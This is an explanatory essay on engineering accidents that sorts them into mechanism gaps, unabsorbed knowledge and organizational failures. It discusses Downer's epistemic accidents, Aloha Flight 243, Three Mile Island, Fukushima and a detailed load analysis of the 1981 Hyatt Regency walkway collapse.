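# Engineering accidents whose lessons were organizational rather than theoretical

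## What an accident can teach: a new mechanism or a failure to use a known one

After a bridge collapses or a machine injures a patient, investigators reconstruct what broke and in what order. They also ask whether nobody knew this could happen, or somebody knew and failed to act. The same question comes up with aircraft, chemical plants, hospital equipment and, more recently, AI systems. Some accidents add to knowledge in physics or computer science, while others show only how people lost, ignored or overruled what was already known.

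An accident comes from a *mechanism gap* if nobody, or nobody in the relevant profession, could have described beforehand the mechanism that caused it. It comes from an *organizational failure* if people understood the mechanism but checking, communication, authority or incentives failed. Two kinds of organizational failure need separate names because they need different repairs. In a *process failure*, a check is missing or someone skips it, as when an inspector signs for a weld without looking at it. In a *communication failure*, somebody has the information but it does not reach the person who decides.

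Both kinds of accident are common enough to have been studied. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Learning from failure* lists inadequate design checks and indifference to warning signs among the factors that recur in failures that look different, such as the collapse of the FIU bridge in Florida and the 2019 damage to the spillway of an English reservoir dam. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found unheeded warnings before every one, according to the sociologist John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Turner called such accidents failures of foresight. Downer objects that some accidents come with no warning anyone could have recognized, because engineers acted on a well-founded belief that proved false. Downer calls these "epistemic accidents".

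Many accidents fit neither description well. Some involve *unabsorbed knowledge*, which has been published or is held by some specialists but has not reached the codes, training or habits of the people designing the system. Julie Mark Cohen, a forensic structural engineer, gives an example in STRUCTURE's *Unrecognized Knowledge*. In the early 2000s, the designers of a marine structure specified high-strength steel rods galvanized with zinc to protect them from rust. The rods fractured soon after installation. Galvanizing had made them prone to stress corrosion and to hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the metal and makes it brittle. A galvanizing standard had included a warning since 1974 about steel stronger than roughly 150,000 pounds per square inch, and the rods belonged to a grade with that number in its name. Cohen attributes the failure to structural engineers not recognizing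 this available knowledge as theirs to use.

### Who knew?

Saying that people knew about a failure mechanism before an accident means little without specifying which people. Suppose a firm hangs a seafront walkway from bolts made of a new coated steel. Salt air gets under the coating, the steel cracks from within, and after two winters a bolt snaps and a section of the walkway drops. In the table, the physical failure stays the same, but who knew about the mechanism changes.

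| Who knew that such bolts crack in sea air | What happened | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No laboratory had kept this steel under load in salt air for long enough to see a crack | Mechanism gap | Experiments to find the conditions for cracking, then a theory that explains them |
| A few specialists | Two corrosion chemists had published the effect; the structural codes had nothing on it | Unabsorbed knowledge | New clauses in the codes, new material in courses, review of designs by a corrosion specialist |
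| The profession and its codes | The code had a clause against this coating near the sea, and nobody at the firm compared the order with the code | Organizational failure (process) | A compulsory check, with one named person responsible for it |
| The firm | A maintenance crew had reported cracked bolts at another site, and the report stayed in the depot | Organizational failure (communication) | A route from crews to designers, and a duty on designers to reply |
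| The person deciding | The project manager had read the crew's report and kept the bolts so as to open on time | Organizational failure (authority and incentives) | Power to stop the work for someone with no stake in the opening date |

Real accidents do not fit these rows so neatly. The galvanized rods probably belong under unabsorbed knowledge, because the warning appeared in a standard about galvanizing, a neighboring trade, and structural engineers seem not to have treated it as part of their own reading. But the standard was published, so the owner of a broken quay might say that the profession knew and the designers failed to look.

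Whether an accident counts as a mechanism gap can also depend on whose knowledge is considered. If some metallurgist could have described the process but no structural engineer could, the accident is a mechanism gap for structural engineering and unabsorbed knowledge for engineering as a whole. The second label is more useful here because anyone trying to prevent a repeat then knows that an answer already exists and where to look for it.

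Cohen writes in STRUCTURE that forensic structural engineers often check a failed structure against the same codes and standards that its designers used, and that judges and juries then rely on that body of knowledge to decide whether the designers met the standard of care. Such an inquiry can establish whether the designers departed from the codes, but it is poorly suited to finding something that the codes left out and another field had already published. Investigators may therefore mistake their own unfamiliarity with that work for a gap in human knowledge.

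One attempt to count how often the knowledge needed to prevent an accident already existed comes from the chemical industry. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) deals with chemical reactions that run out of control and cause fires, explosions or toxic releases. *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a slide presentation from the federal workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, lists 167 incidents and 108 deaths in 21 years, and adds that the information needed for prevention was documented and public in over 90% of the incidents studied. The board's lead investigator, John Murphy, worded the finding slightly differently in Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards*, saying that information on the hazards was obtainable from public literature in at least 90% of the accidents analyzed.

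Murphy's version is the weaker claim and is easier to defend. A handbook may record that two substances react violently without recording what they will do in a particular vessel. The board stresses that the hazard depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, concentration and stray impurities, which somebody still has to work out for each plant. So the figure is good evidence that wholly unknown hazards were rare among these incidents. It doesn't show whether the firm had read the literature or whether the manager on shift had heard of it, which we would need to know to distinguish unabsorbed knowledge from organizational failure. It is also hard to apply to younger technologies, which have had less time to build up a literature.

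Counts of "human error" are even less helpful. *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures* scored 23 major structural accidents on a set of judgments and found that human errors of some kind were the dominant reasons for them. An engineer who leaves a load out of a calculation makes an error, and so does one who relies on a theory that everyone uses but that turns out to be wrong, yet the lessons of the two cases are very different.

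### Knowing that and knowing why

The word "knowledge" is also ambiguous because someone may know that a kind of failure occurs without being able to explain and calculate how it comes about. Metal fatigue, the gradual weakening of metal under repeated loading, is the standard example. In the mid-19th century, engineers noticed that apparently sound machine parts failed as they aged. They were researching the problem by 1849, and by the 1870s, according to Downer, they had carefully documented how various alloys failed, although they still did not understand the causes.

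Knowing that a part fails, without knowing why, is often enough to prevent an accident. An engineer with good records of how many loadings an axle survives can retire axles early without any theory of what happens inside the steel. But the records are not a reliable guide to a new alloy, an unfamiliar shape or a different climate, because no one has observed those cases. In the walkway example, a maintenance crew may know that the bolts crack near the sea and replace them every spring, but it could not predict whether a thicker bolt would last longer or crack sooner.

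An organizational failure therefore does not become a mechanism gap just because nobody could explain the mechanism. A firm that has seen its bolts crack can stop using them even if it doesn't know why they crack. But the knowledge must be specific enough to change a decision. If it were enough to know that metal parts sometimes break, every accident would count as foreseeable, and if people had to know about each crack and the minute of each event, none would. Disputes over whether people "knew" are often about how detailed their knowledge had to be.

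### Proximate and contributing causes

The *proximate cause* of an accident is the last physical or software event that produced the loss. A *contributing cause* is a condition or decision that made the proximate cause possible or let it go uncorrected. For the walkway, the proximate cause is the bolt snapping. The contributing causes might include the order that nobody checked, the report left in the depot and the five-year gap between scheduled inspections.

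All five rows of the table share one proximate cause. A laboratory examination of the broken bolt, however accurate, could not show whether the accident involved a new mechanism or a failure to use a known one, because that depends on who knew about the cracking and what they did. The evidence for that is in meeting minutes, letters, drawings, training records and interviews.

Official definitions of causes differ somewhat. In its rules for investigating mishaps, NASA (2017) defines a proximate cause as an event that directly resulted in the undesired outcome and whose removal would have prevented it. Earlier events whose removal would also have prevented the outcome are intermediate causes or root causes. A "contributing factor" is something that may have contributed to the accident but whose removal would not, on its own, have prevented it. The five-year inspection schedule might be a contributing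 factor if the bolt would have snapped before even a yearly inspection. "Contributing cause" in the broad sense covers all of these categories.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, has a looser test. It counts as a contributing factor anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe, according to the definition given in IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023). IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants accident reports to speak only of contributing factors. It argues that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes", and that the public then blames a few people for a few easily avoided mistakes. The worry about blame is reasonable, but the change would remove a useful distinction between a condition without which the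 accident could not have happened and one that only made it more likely.

Cohen holds that overlooking available knowledge is not necessarily negligent, but that failing to recognize one's own ignorance and ask for advice may be. An accident can therefore result from a failure to use existing knowledge without anyone being at fault.

NASA defines a root cause as an organizational factor and instructs analysts to keep asking "why" until they have identified such factors or run out of data. Investigators who follow this instruction will nearly always find an organizational cause, whatever the physics of the accident, so the rule for when to stop can determine their conclusion before the inquiry starts.

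### What the verdict changes

When an accident involves an unknown mechanism, engineers need experiments and theory to reproduce the failure and work out which conditions make it dangerous. Until they do, the same process continues in every other copy of the design. When metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner in 1954, the wreck sank, and investigators could not deduce that stress was concentrating at the corners of the square windows. Downer notes that a second Comet was lost to the same cause within four months. Retraining the crews or reorganizing the airline would not have prevented the second loss.

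An organizational failure calls for changes to who must check the work, whom a worried engineer can tell, and who has the authority to stop the work. More research is the wrong response, but a tempting one because it offends nobody and no manager loses their job. If the accident happened instead because engineers had not absorbed existing knowledge, the experiments have already been done and the staff may be conscientious, so the effort has to go into codes, teaching and outside review.

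Many accidents have more than one kind of cause, and asking who knew what about each cause is more informative than giving the whole event a single label. In 1994 the Northridge earthquake in California exposed a large number of fractured welds in steel-framed buildings. Cohen reports in STRUCTURE that most of them were in joints with unusually large members, which had "size effects", meaning that the joints did not behave like smaller ones. Designers had concentrated the earthquake resistance in a few places, probably to save labor. Cohen classes this as unrecognized knowledge because systems theory already favored spreading the resistance evenly through a building. But Cohen also says that no laboratory had built and tested connections with the larger shapes, and that textbooks from the 1970s onward showed such layouts without mentioning the lack of tests. The missing tests look like a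 gap in knowledge of the mechanism, the textbooks' omission like a failure of communication, and the saving on labor like an incentive.

Five well-documented cases put the distinction under more strain:

- **Hyatt Regency walkways, Kansas City, 1981.** Two suspended walkways fell into a hotel lobby and killed 114 people, after a design change doubled the load on a connection that nobody had calculated.
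- **Challenger, 1986.** The space shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, when seals that some engineers already distrusted failed in cold weather.
- **Therac-25, 1985–87.** A radiation-therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses through software errors, and it lacked the hardware safeguards of earlier models.
- **Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940.** A suspension bridge in Washington State twisted itself apart in a moderate wind four months after it opened.
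- **London Millennium Bridge, 2000.** A new footbridge swayed sideways under its opening-day crowd, by an effect that a few engineers had already described in print.

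## Accidents caused by well-founded beliefs that were false

Downer's account of epistemic accidents is the best argument that mechanism gaps are real and that good management could never remove them all. In these accidents, the machine fails because engineers acted on a false belief they had good reason to hold, not because anyone skipped a check or withheld a memo.

### Why a test can miss a false belief

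Engineers can't fly an airliner for twenty years before selling it to learn how it behaves over that time, so they run quicker, cheaper tests instead. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) starts from this substitution. A safety test has to reproduce every real-world condition that affects the result while leaving out the actual danger, which is why test flights carry no passengers.

But no tester can know that the list of things to reproduce is complete. Potentially unlimited factors might affect a result, and a tester can control only some of them. Deciding that temperature matters and paint color does not requires a theory about the object under test. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. A further test could check whether the first was representative, but it would require its own assumptions about what to include.

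Testing is least likely to catch errors that everyone in a profession shares, because the people who assess a design tend to hold the same beliefs as the people who drew it. If designers think that salt air is harmless to a joint, they leave out any protection against it. Testers who think the same leave salt air out of the test, so the joint passes.

Downer concludes that epistemic accidents must exist as a matter of logic, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the most rigorous beliefs contain some uncertainty. This doesn't quite follow, since the false beliefs behind real accidents might all have been careless rather than well-founded. Given how many machines people have built, the conclusion is very probably true, but only actual cases can establish it or show how common such accidents are. Downer doesn't claim that they are common, and allows that many accidents,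 perhaps most, result from organizational errors.

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, discusses an objection from the historians of technology Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant, that engineers want usefulness more than truth and that most of what they build works most of the time. Downer accepts this for most engineering but not for systems that must almost never fail. A critical part of such a system is commonly required to average at least a billion hours between failures, and a single test copy would have to run without failing for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers instead test components to a lower standard and combine the results on paper. If two independent components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and the system needs only one of them, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. That figure holds only if the components are independent,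 which no practical test can confirm at such low probabilities. An overlooked variable can therefore undermine the safety case for a reactor even if it would hardly matter in a kettle.

Clear examples of accidents caused by well-founded but false beliefs are hard to find. Downer's *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* opens with a near miss from the 1990s, when a German company gave a common bacterium a gene that made it turn plant waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into soil with its normal microorganisms, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. How close the bacterium came to release is disputed, and the lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. But it was already well known that farm soil is full of living things, and Downer remarks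 that the agency's assumptions suited chemicals better than organisms. The episode therefore looks more like a failure to apply existing knowledge than a gap in scientific understanding.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is an accident over Hawaii. On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 left Hilo for Honolulu with 95 people on board. As it leveled off at 24,000 feet, an 18-foot length of the upper fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The decompression swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

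The failure began in a lap joint, where one sheet of the aluminum skin overlapped the next. *Boeing 737-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, describes how these joints worked on early 737s. The sheets overlapped by about three inches, and an adhesive and three rows of rivets held them together. The designers intended the adhesive, not the rivets, to carry the load from the pressurized cabin. The adhesive came on a cloth tape that workers had to keep very cold until they used it. Downer explains that tape applied too cold gathered condensation, while tape that warmed too early began to set before it was in place. Either way the bond was poor, and some areas did not bond at all.

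Salt water got into the gaps between the metal sheets, corroded them and forced them further apart. As the adhesive failed, the rivets took over the load. Their heads sat in cone-shaped holes cut through the full thickness of the upper sheet, which left a sharp edge where stress concentrated. Each flight stretched and relaxed the skin, and small fatigue cracks grew from one rivet hole after another. Engineers call this pattern multiple site damage. The individual cracks are hard to detect, but they can suddenly join into one long crack.

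Boeing had planned for cracks in the fuselage skin. Its engineers divided the fuselage into ten-inch-square panels bounded by metal *tear straps*, which were meant to redirect a spreading crack. The skin would then flap open around a panel and release air without endangering the aircraft. The design allowed for a rupture of up to 40 inches, because the engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. They drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted.

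Engineers pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life of 75,000 flights, without producing a major crack. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than its design life but far fewer than the test fuselage had survived. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, had flawed joints and flew in warm sea air. The engineers had counted pressurizations because they regarded these as the main cause of fatigue, so their test left out the effects of age, salt and bad adhesive.

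Downer says the false belief was that multiple site damage could not grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. The FAA partly agrees. It lists controlled flapping of the skin among the assumptions that proved flawed, and adds that several tests and fleet experience had seemed to validate it. Because anyone was expected to notice a flap in the skin, the special inspection program for older 737s excluded the thin fuselage skin.

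### What the airline, Boeing and the regulator knew

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, placed the main fault elsewhere. The probable cause given in the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* is that the airline's maintenance program failed to detect significant disbonding and fatigue damage. There was plenty of warning that such damage might be present:

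- **1970:** Operators first reported corrosion in the lap joints.
- **1972:** Boeing stopped using the adhesive joint in new aircraft, switched to a thicker one in which the rivets carried the load, and issued a bulletin on inspecting the old joints for corrosion.
- **1974:** Boeing extended the bulletin to fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet seen one in service.
- **1984:** Aloha itself reported the first fatigue crack in a disbonded joint.
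- **1987:** A foreign airline reported several more. Boeing upgraded its bulletin to an alert, and the FAA made some of the inspections compulsory.

These dates come from the FAA's account and from *Safety Recommendation* (1989), the NTSB's letter explaining its findings to the FAA. According to the letter, the 1974 bulletin warned that prolonged flying with disbonded joints would cause fatigue cracks. The letter also reports that in October 1987, six months before the accident, Boeing's continued fatigue testing of a rear fuselage section revealed multiple site cracking. This is hard to reconcile with Downer's statement that the aircraft performed in every test just as calculations predicted.

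The compulsory inspections covered only the lap joints along stringer 4, one of the numbered stiffeners that run the length of the fuselage, although Boeing's bulletin had called for inspecting the other lap joints as well. Searchers at sea did not recover the missing section, but the NTSB inferred from what remained that the failure had most probably started along stringer 10 on the left side. Aloha had previously found a 7.5-inch crack in the same joint on another of its 737s.

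Aloha did a heavy inspection every 15,000 flight hours, which seemed strict because Boeing recommended one every 20,000. But fatigue in a fuselage depends much more on how often it is pressurized than on hours in the air, and the accident aircraft's flights had averaged only 24 minutes. The FAA says that Aloha accumulated flights at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed. At that rate, 15,000 hours included one and a half times as many flights as Boeing had expected in 20,000, which is the figure the NTSB gives.

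Aloha's inspections were no better. The airline divided each one into 52 separate packages, so nobody assessed the whole aircraft at once. One inspector learned crack detection on the job from a colleague who had two hours of formal training in it. After the accident, investigators found cracks along stringer 4 that the compulsory inspection should have revealed, but they could not establish whether Aloha's staff had done that inspection badly or skipped it. In November 1987 Boeing had examined Aloha's maintenance at the airline's request and noted the deteriorated condition of its most-flown 737s. According to the FAA, Boeing preferred to discuss this only with Aloha, and the government inspector responsible for the airline could not get the findings. A passenger boarding the accident flight noticed a crack in the fuselage but did not tell the crew.

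Aloha's maintenance failures explain why an aircraft with badly cracked joints was still carrying passengers. The NTSB considered the damage technically detectable, so proper inspections could have prevented the accident even if nobody understood how the cracks would join. But the maintenance failures do much less to explain why a cracked joint took the roof off. That explanation requires the false belief about the tear straps, which better maintenance would not have corrected.

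Even that belief had less support in 1988 than when Boeing designed the aircraft. According to the FAA's account, a 737-200 broke up over Taiwan in 1981 because of extensive corrosion in its lower fuselage. In 1985, a faulty repair to the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines 747 led to undetected fatigue cracking that defeated the aircraft's fail-safe design. Only four of the 524 people on board survived. Both accidents showed that hidden damage could defeat a structure designed to fail safely, although an engineer could reasonably have treated them as special cases because neither involved cracks linking along a lap joint.

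According to Downer, Aloha rejected the NTSB's criticism, protesting that the aircraft complied with all the relevant FAA mandates and that the investigators had wrongly made its maintenance look unusual. Downer sympathizes, noting that American accident reports conventionally apportion blame, that maintenance anywhere looks messier up close than in the manual, and that Aloha suffered few if any sanctions. The claim of compliance has some force because the FAA had not required anyone to inspect the joint that failed, which the NTSB itself counted as a contributing cause. But the missed cracks along stringer 4 make full compliance doubtful. If Aloha's maintenance really was typical, the organizational failure extended across much of the industry. That would be a worse finding, and it would not be evidence of a gap in engineers' understanding of how the joint failed.

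Downer also argues that engineers might have acted on the cracks "had they known to look", and that the warnings became visible only in retrospect. This is hard to accept, because Boeing had been telling airlines to inspect these joints for fatigue since 1974. The FAA concluded, more convincingly, that the joint's history was widely known but that people did not fully understand its implications. Downer expects disagreement about Aloha and says that the case illustrates an argument that would stand without it.

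### Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

Downer presents epistemic accidents as an addition to an older class of unavoidable accident. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in 1984 that small, familiar faults will sometimes combine in ways no designer foresaw. Each combination is very improbable, but a system with millions of interacting parts has so many possible combinations that one will eventually occur. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that it was inevitable, not frequent.

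Charles Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Downer retells it, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. Backup valves should have taken over, but they were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the indicator light that would have shown this. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator light gave the wrong reading. None of these faults was remarkable, but together they left the controllers unable to work out what state the reactor was in.

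Perrow thought such accidents were most likely in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*. A complex system has many parts that interact in unfamiliar or invisible ways. In a tightly coupled system, the interactions happen so quickly and automatically that people have little chance to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of one department does not bring down the others. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

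Downer compares the two classes on five points:

| | Normal accident (Three Mile Island) | Epistemic accident (Aloha 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone predict it? | No, because small faults can combine in too many ways | No, because a well-founded false belief looks just like a true one |
| Where is it most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems, which go beyond established theory and experience |
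| Will it happen again? | Almost never in the same form | Probably, in similar machines, until somebody corrects the belief |
| Does it challenge accepted knowledge? | Rarely: engineers already knew that valves stick | Yes: engineers had to revise their ideas about how cracks spread |
| What does it teach? | Only that such coincidences will occur | How to correct the theory, the tests and the design |

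The Aloha accident does not fit the second row well. Engineers had decades of experience with aluminum aircraft skins, and Downer concedes that the accident shows that even a well-established material can surprise them.

Recurrence is the most useful of the five points because it is the easiest to check. The Comet fits the pattern, since the FAA lists three structural break-ups in less than a year, the first in May 1953. After Aloha, changes to maintenance and design rules seem to have worked. Downer wrote in 2010 that no similar incident had occurred since. Some commenters on a rule the FAA proposed in 2006 said Aloha was the last major US accident attributed to widespread fatigue damage, the advanced stage of this kind of cracking (Flight Safety Foundation, 2011).

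On April 1, 2011, a Southwest Airlines 737-300 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 34,000 feet and diverted to Yuma, Arizona, with two people slightly hurt (NTSB, 2013). Fatigue cracks had again opened a lap joint. Flight Safety Foundation's *Rapid Decompression* attributes these cracks to the improper installation of a skin panel. The physical failure resembles Aloha's, but by 2011 the industry knew what fatigue could do to a lap joint, so the Southwest rupture was a process failure. Downer's own account implies that once an accident has exposed a false belief, later accidents from the same belief are avoidable and no longer count as epistemic.

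Perrow regarded accidents that spread from a single failed component as avoidable, at least in principle, if engineers tested and inspected rigorously enough. Downer disagrees with him only about these accidents. A single component can fail because rigorous engineers had good reason to believe something false, and Perrow's scheme does not account for such failures.

### Were there warnings to heed?

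Barry Turner's view of disasters as failures of foresight conflicts with both classes. Turner argues that the warnings are there, but the simplifications that every organization relies on hide them. Downer replies that there may be no warnings to hide, because complicated machines produce odd readings and minor faults all the time, and the ones that matter may look like the rest until one of them causes a fatal accident. Downer interprets the Challenger disaster similarly, disagreeing with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account.

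Turner accepted that acting on warnings is often extremely difficult, and Downer accepts that most accidents probably do have organizational causes. They disagree about whether a particular signal stood out at the time, which hindsight bias makes hard to judge after a disaster. The best evidence is documents written beforehand. At Three Mile Island, a tag covering a light would have meant nothing to anyone the day before the accident. But before the Aloha accident, the airline had a bulletin that named the type of joint, the type of damage and the inspection needed to find it. That was recognizable as a warning without hindsight, so the Aloha accident supports Turner's view, at least on maintenance.

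### Fukushima and the age of a belief

Downer also suggests that the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 was, at least in part, an epistemic accident. The plant's flood defenses performed as designed, but a tsunami overwhelmed them because the designers had underestimated the largest earthquake, and therefore the largest tsunami, that could occur off that coast. Their estimate followed the best seismology of the time. Regulators missed the error because their models for assessing the defenses used the same earthquake assumptions.

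In a footnote, however, Downer concedes that the design may not have reflected the best seismology available by the time of the accident. If we expect operators to reassess and rebuild their plants as the science changes, Fukushima's claim to the label is, in Downer's words, "arguably diminished". The original designers may have faced a mechanism gap. For the people running the plant in 2011, the newer seismology would have been either unabsorbed knowledge or knowledge they had but did not use. Downer describes such scientific changes as contested, which complicates any verdict. Operators cannot rebuild a sea wall after every new paper, so someone has to judge when the evidence became strong enough to require action.

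Whether the belief behind the Aloha accident was well founded also depends on the date. When Boeing built the aircraft in 1969, nobody had yet reported corrosion in a lap joint, and good evidence supported the belief that cracks would grow slowly and that the skin would open in a harmless flap. By April 1988, Boeing had abandoned that joint design, warned airlines about fatigue and seen multiple site cracking in its own test. Engineers still did not expect the cracks to link up fast enough to defeat the tear straps, but the airline and the regulator already had enough evidence to see that someone should inspect every joint.

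## The Hyatt Regency walkways: a load calculation that nobody made

The collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City is a simpler case than the Aloha accident, because the engineers had no well-founded belief that turned out to be false. On July 17, 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, between 1,500 and 2,000 people had gathered for a dance in its atrium, a lobby about 50 feet high. Three walkways crossed the atrium, with the second-floor walkway directly below the fourth-floor one and the third-floor walkway off to one side. At about 7:05 p.m. the fourth-floor walkway came away from the rods that held it to the roof, and it and the second-floor walkway fell onto the crowd.

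The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, investigated at the city's request. Its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives 113 dead, including two who died later of their injuries, and 186 injured. *Walkway Collapse Kansas City Missouri 1981* (2011), from the bureau's successor, NIST, repeats those figures. Later accounts usually give 114 dead, as does the Missouri Court of Appeals' ruling in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), which describes the engineers' work in detail.

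### Why two rods doubled the load

Each walkway rested on three hollow steel box beams. A vertical steel rod passed through a hole near each end of each beam, and the beam sat on a nut and washer on the rod. The connection that failed was where the beam pressed down on the nut.

In the original drawings, one continuous rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. Let P be the load that one walkway puts on one rod. The nuts under the fourth-floor and second-floor beams each carry P, and the rod above the fourth floor carries 2P. This arrangement is like two people hanging from the same rope, one above the other, with each person's hands supporting only their own weight.

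Havens Steel Company, which made the steelwork, replaced each continuous rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod hung from that beam through a second hole four inches away. The second-floor walkway's load, P, now pulled down on the fourth-floor beam, which doubled the load on the nut under that beam from P to 2P. The upper rod still carried 2P, so anyone who considered only the rods would have seen no difference.

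Calculating P takes a few lines. From the drawings, the National Bureau of Standards estimated that one span of walkway weighed about 16,500 pounds. The design also had to allow for a crowd weighing 100 pounds per square foot, or about 24,100 pounds per span. Each pair of rods held up the equivalent of one span per walkway, so each connection had to carry half of the combined 40,600 pounds for one walkway, or 20.3 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The fourth-floor connection held up two walkways, so it had to carry 40.7 kips.

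### How far short the connection fell

The steel rules behind the Kansas City code implied a safety factor of at least 1.67, so a connection designed to carry 40.7 kips should have held about 68 kips before it failed. The bureau built copies of the connection, loaded them until they failed, and used the results to estimate the strength of the real ones.

| | One continuous rod (as drawn) | Two rods (as built) |
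|---|---|---|
| Walkways hanging from the fourth-floor connection | One | Two |
| Load required by the code | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Breaking strength expected under the code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Average breaking strength, from the tests | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Share of the expected strength | About 60% | About 27% |

The bureau estimated that the most heavily loaded of these connections carried 21.4 kips at the time of the collapse, barely half the load the code required it to support. The walkways' own weight accounted for 18.9 kips, and the people on them added only 2.5 kips. A television crew had filmed the second-floor walkway a few minutes earlier, and the bureau concluded from the tape that at most about 63 people were on the two walkways.

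The estimated strength of that connection was 18.2 kips, less than the weight it had already been carrying for a year. The test results had a margin of error of about plus or minus 2 kips, and pieces from the wreckage were somewhat stronger than most of the copies, but it still seems safe to conclude that the walkways could hold little more than their own weight. *Hyatt Failure from the Perspective of a Forensic Engineer* (2000) reports a calculation that the dead weight alone would have permanently bent the connections by a large amount, and raises the question of why nobody noticed. Part of the reason may be that two layers of gypsum board, added as fire protection, covered the sides and bottom of each walkway.

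Even the original connection had only about 60% of the strength that the code implied, so the change of rods was not the whole cause. The original connection would have survived that evening, when the greatest load on a second-floor connection was 11.5 kips. But under the full crowd required by the code, the load would have been 20.3 kips against an average strength of 20.5. The third-floor walkway kept its continuous rods and did not fall, but it was wider and heavier, and its connections had only about 53% of the expected strength. The rods were also too weak under the rules, which allowed 21.3 kips on each. The upper rods had to carry 40.7 kips in either arrangement, though none of them broke.

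### What engineers already knew

The bureau considered whether dancing had contributed to the collapse, and calculated that each dancing couple would have added only about 95 pounds to the load on a rod. At least one witness had reported people dancing on the walkways, and rhythmic movement can shake a structure far more than the dancers' weight alone would. But the band was playing at about 1.1 beats per second, well below the walkways' natural rate of vertical vibration of around seven cycles per second. The investigators also found that neither materials nor workmanship had played a significant role.

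An engineer in 1978 could not have looked up the connection's strength of 18.6 kips, because the standard steel manual did not include connections of this type. According to the National Bureau of Standards, nobody could be reasonably certain of the strength without test data or a proven method of calculation.

Structural engineers nevertheless understood the mechanism of the collapse. They knew that a heavy load on a small area of thin steel can bend or crush it, and the steel rules required stiffening plates where such loads would otherwise overstress a beam. The connection had no stiffeners and no plate to spread the load. An engineer could have added them, chosen a standard connection or paid for a test like the ones the bureau later ran. An engineer could also have found that the load had doubled without any test, by sketching what was hanging from what. *Hyatt Failure from the Perspective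 of a Forensic Engineer* describes the questions of load, stress and deformation as "quite simple".

### From the first drawing to the review stamp

G.C.E. International was responsible for the hotel's structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under Gillum's supervision.

The trouble began with drawing S405.1, which, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals, showed the connection but omitted the loads, the stiffeners and the special weld that the connection needed. It also specified ordinary steel for the rods instead of high-strength steel. Duncan's preliminary sketches had included some load information that was missing from the final version. Duncan testified that Havens was supposed to design the connection, but Havens thought the engineers had already designed the one in the drawing.

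Rechtien (2014) points out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that either firm could have designed the connection, but the drawing was so ambiguous that neither did. Structure magazine (2014) describes the collapse as a case of "no design" rather than poor design. Communication failed because Havens did not learn that it was supposed to design the connection, not because a warning was lost.

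Early in 1979 Havens proposed the two-rod arrangement because it was easier to assemble. Accounts of how the engineers approved it conflict:

- According to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, a teaching case from Texas A&M University, Havens testified that it had telephoned G.C.E. for approval, and G.C.E. denied receiving the call.
- Bernhardt (2016), in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, relies on a chronology by Gregory Luth. In this version, the engineers' project manager approved the change conditionally and G.C.E. asked for a formal request, which Havens never sent.
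- The Missouri Court of Appeals accepted that Duncan had approved the change and had assured one of the architects that it was structurally sound. Duncan's side argued that the architect had asked only about its appearance.

The telephone calls matter less than the dispute suggests, because G.C.E. soon had a chance to check the change on paper. Fabricators prepare shop drawings to show exactly how they will cut and assemble the steel, and engineers review them before work starts. On February 16, 1979, G.C.E. received 42 of these drawings from Havens, including shop drawing 30, which showed the revised connection. G.C.E. returned them ten days later with its review stamp.

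A technician at G.C.E. compared the sizes and materials with the design drawings and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan answered that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of any connection of this kind, but Duncan did not review it or sketch how the parts fitted together. The court observes in a footnote that the faults in the original drawings might not have been critical if someone had reviewed the shop drawings properly.

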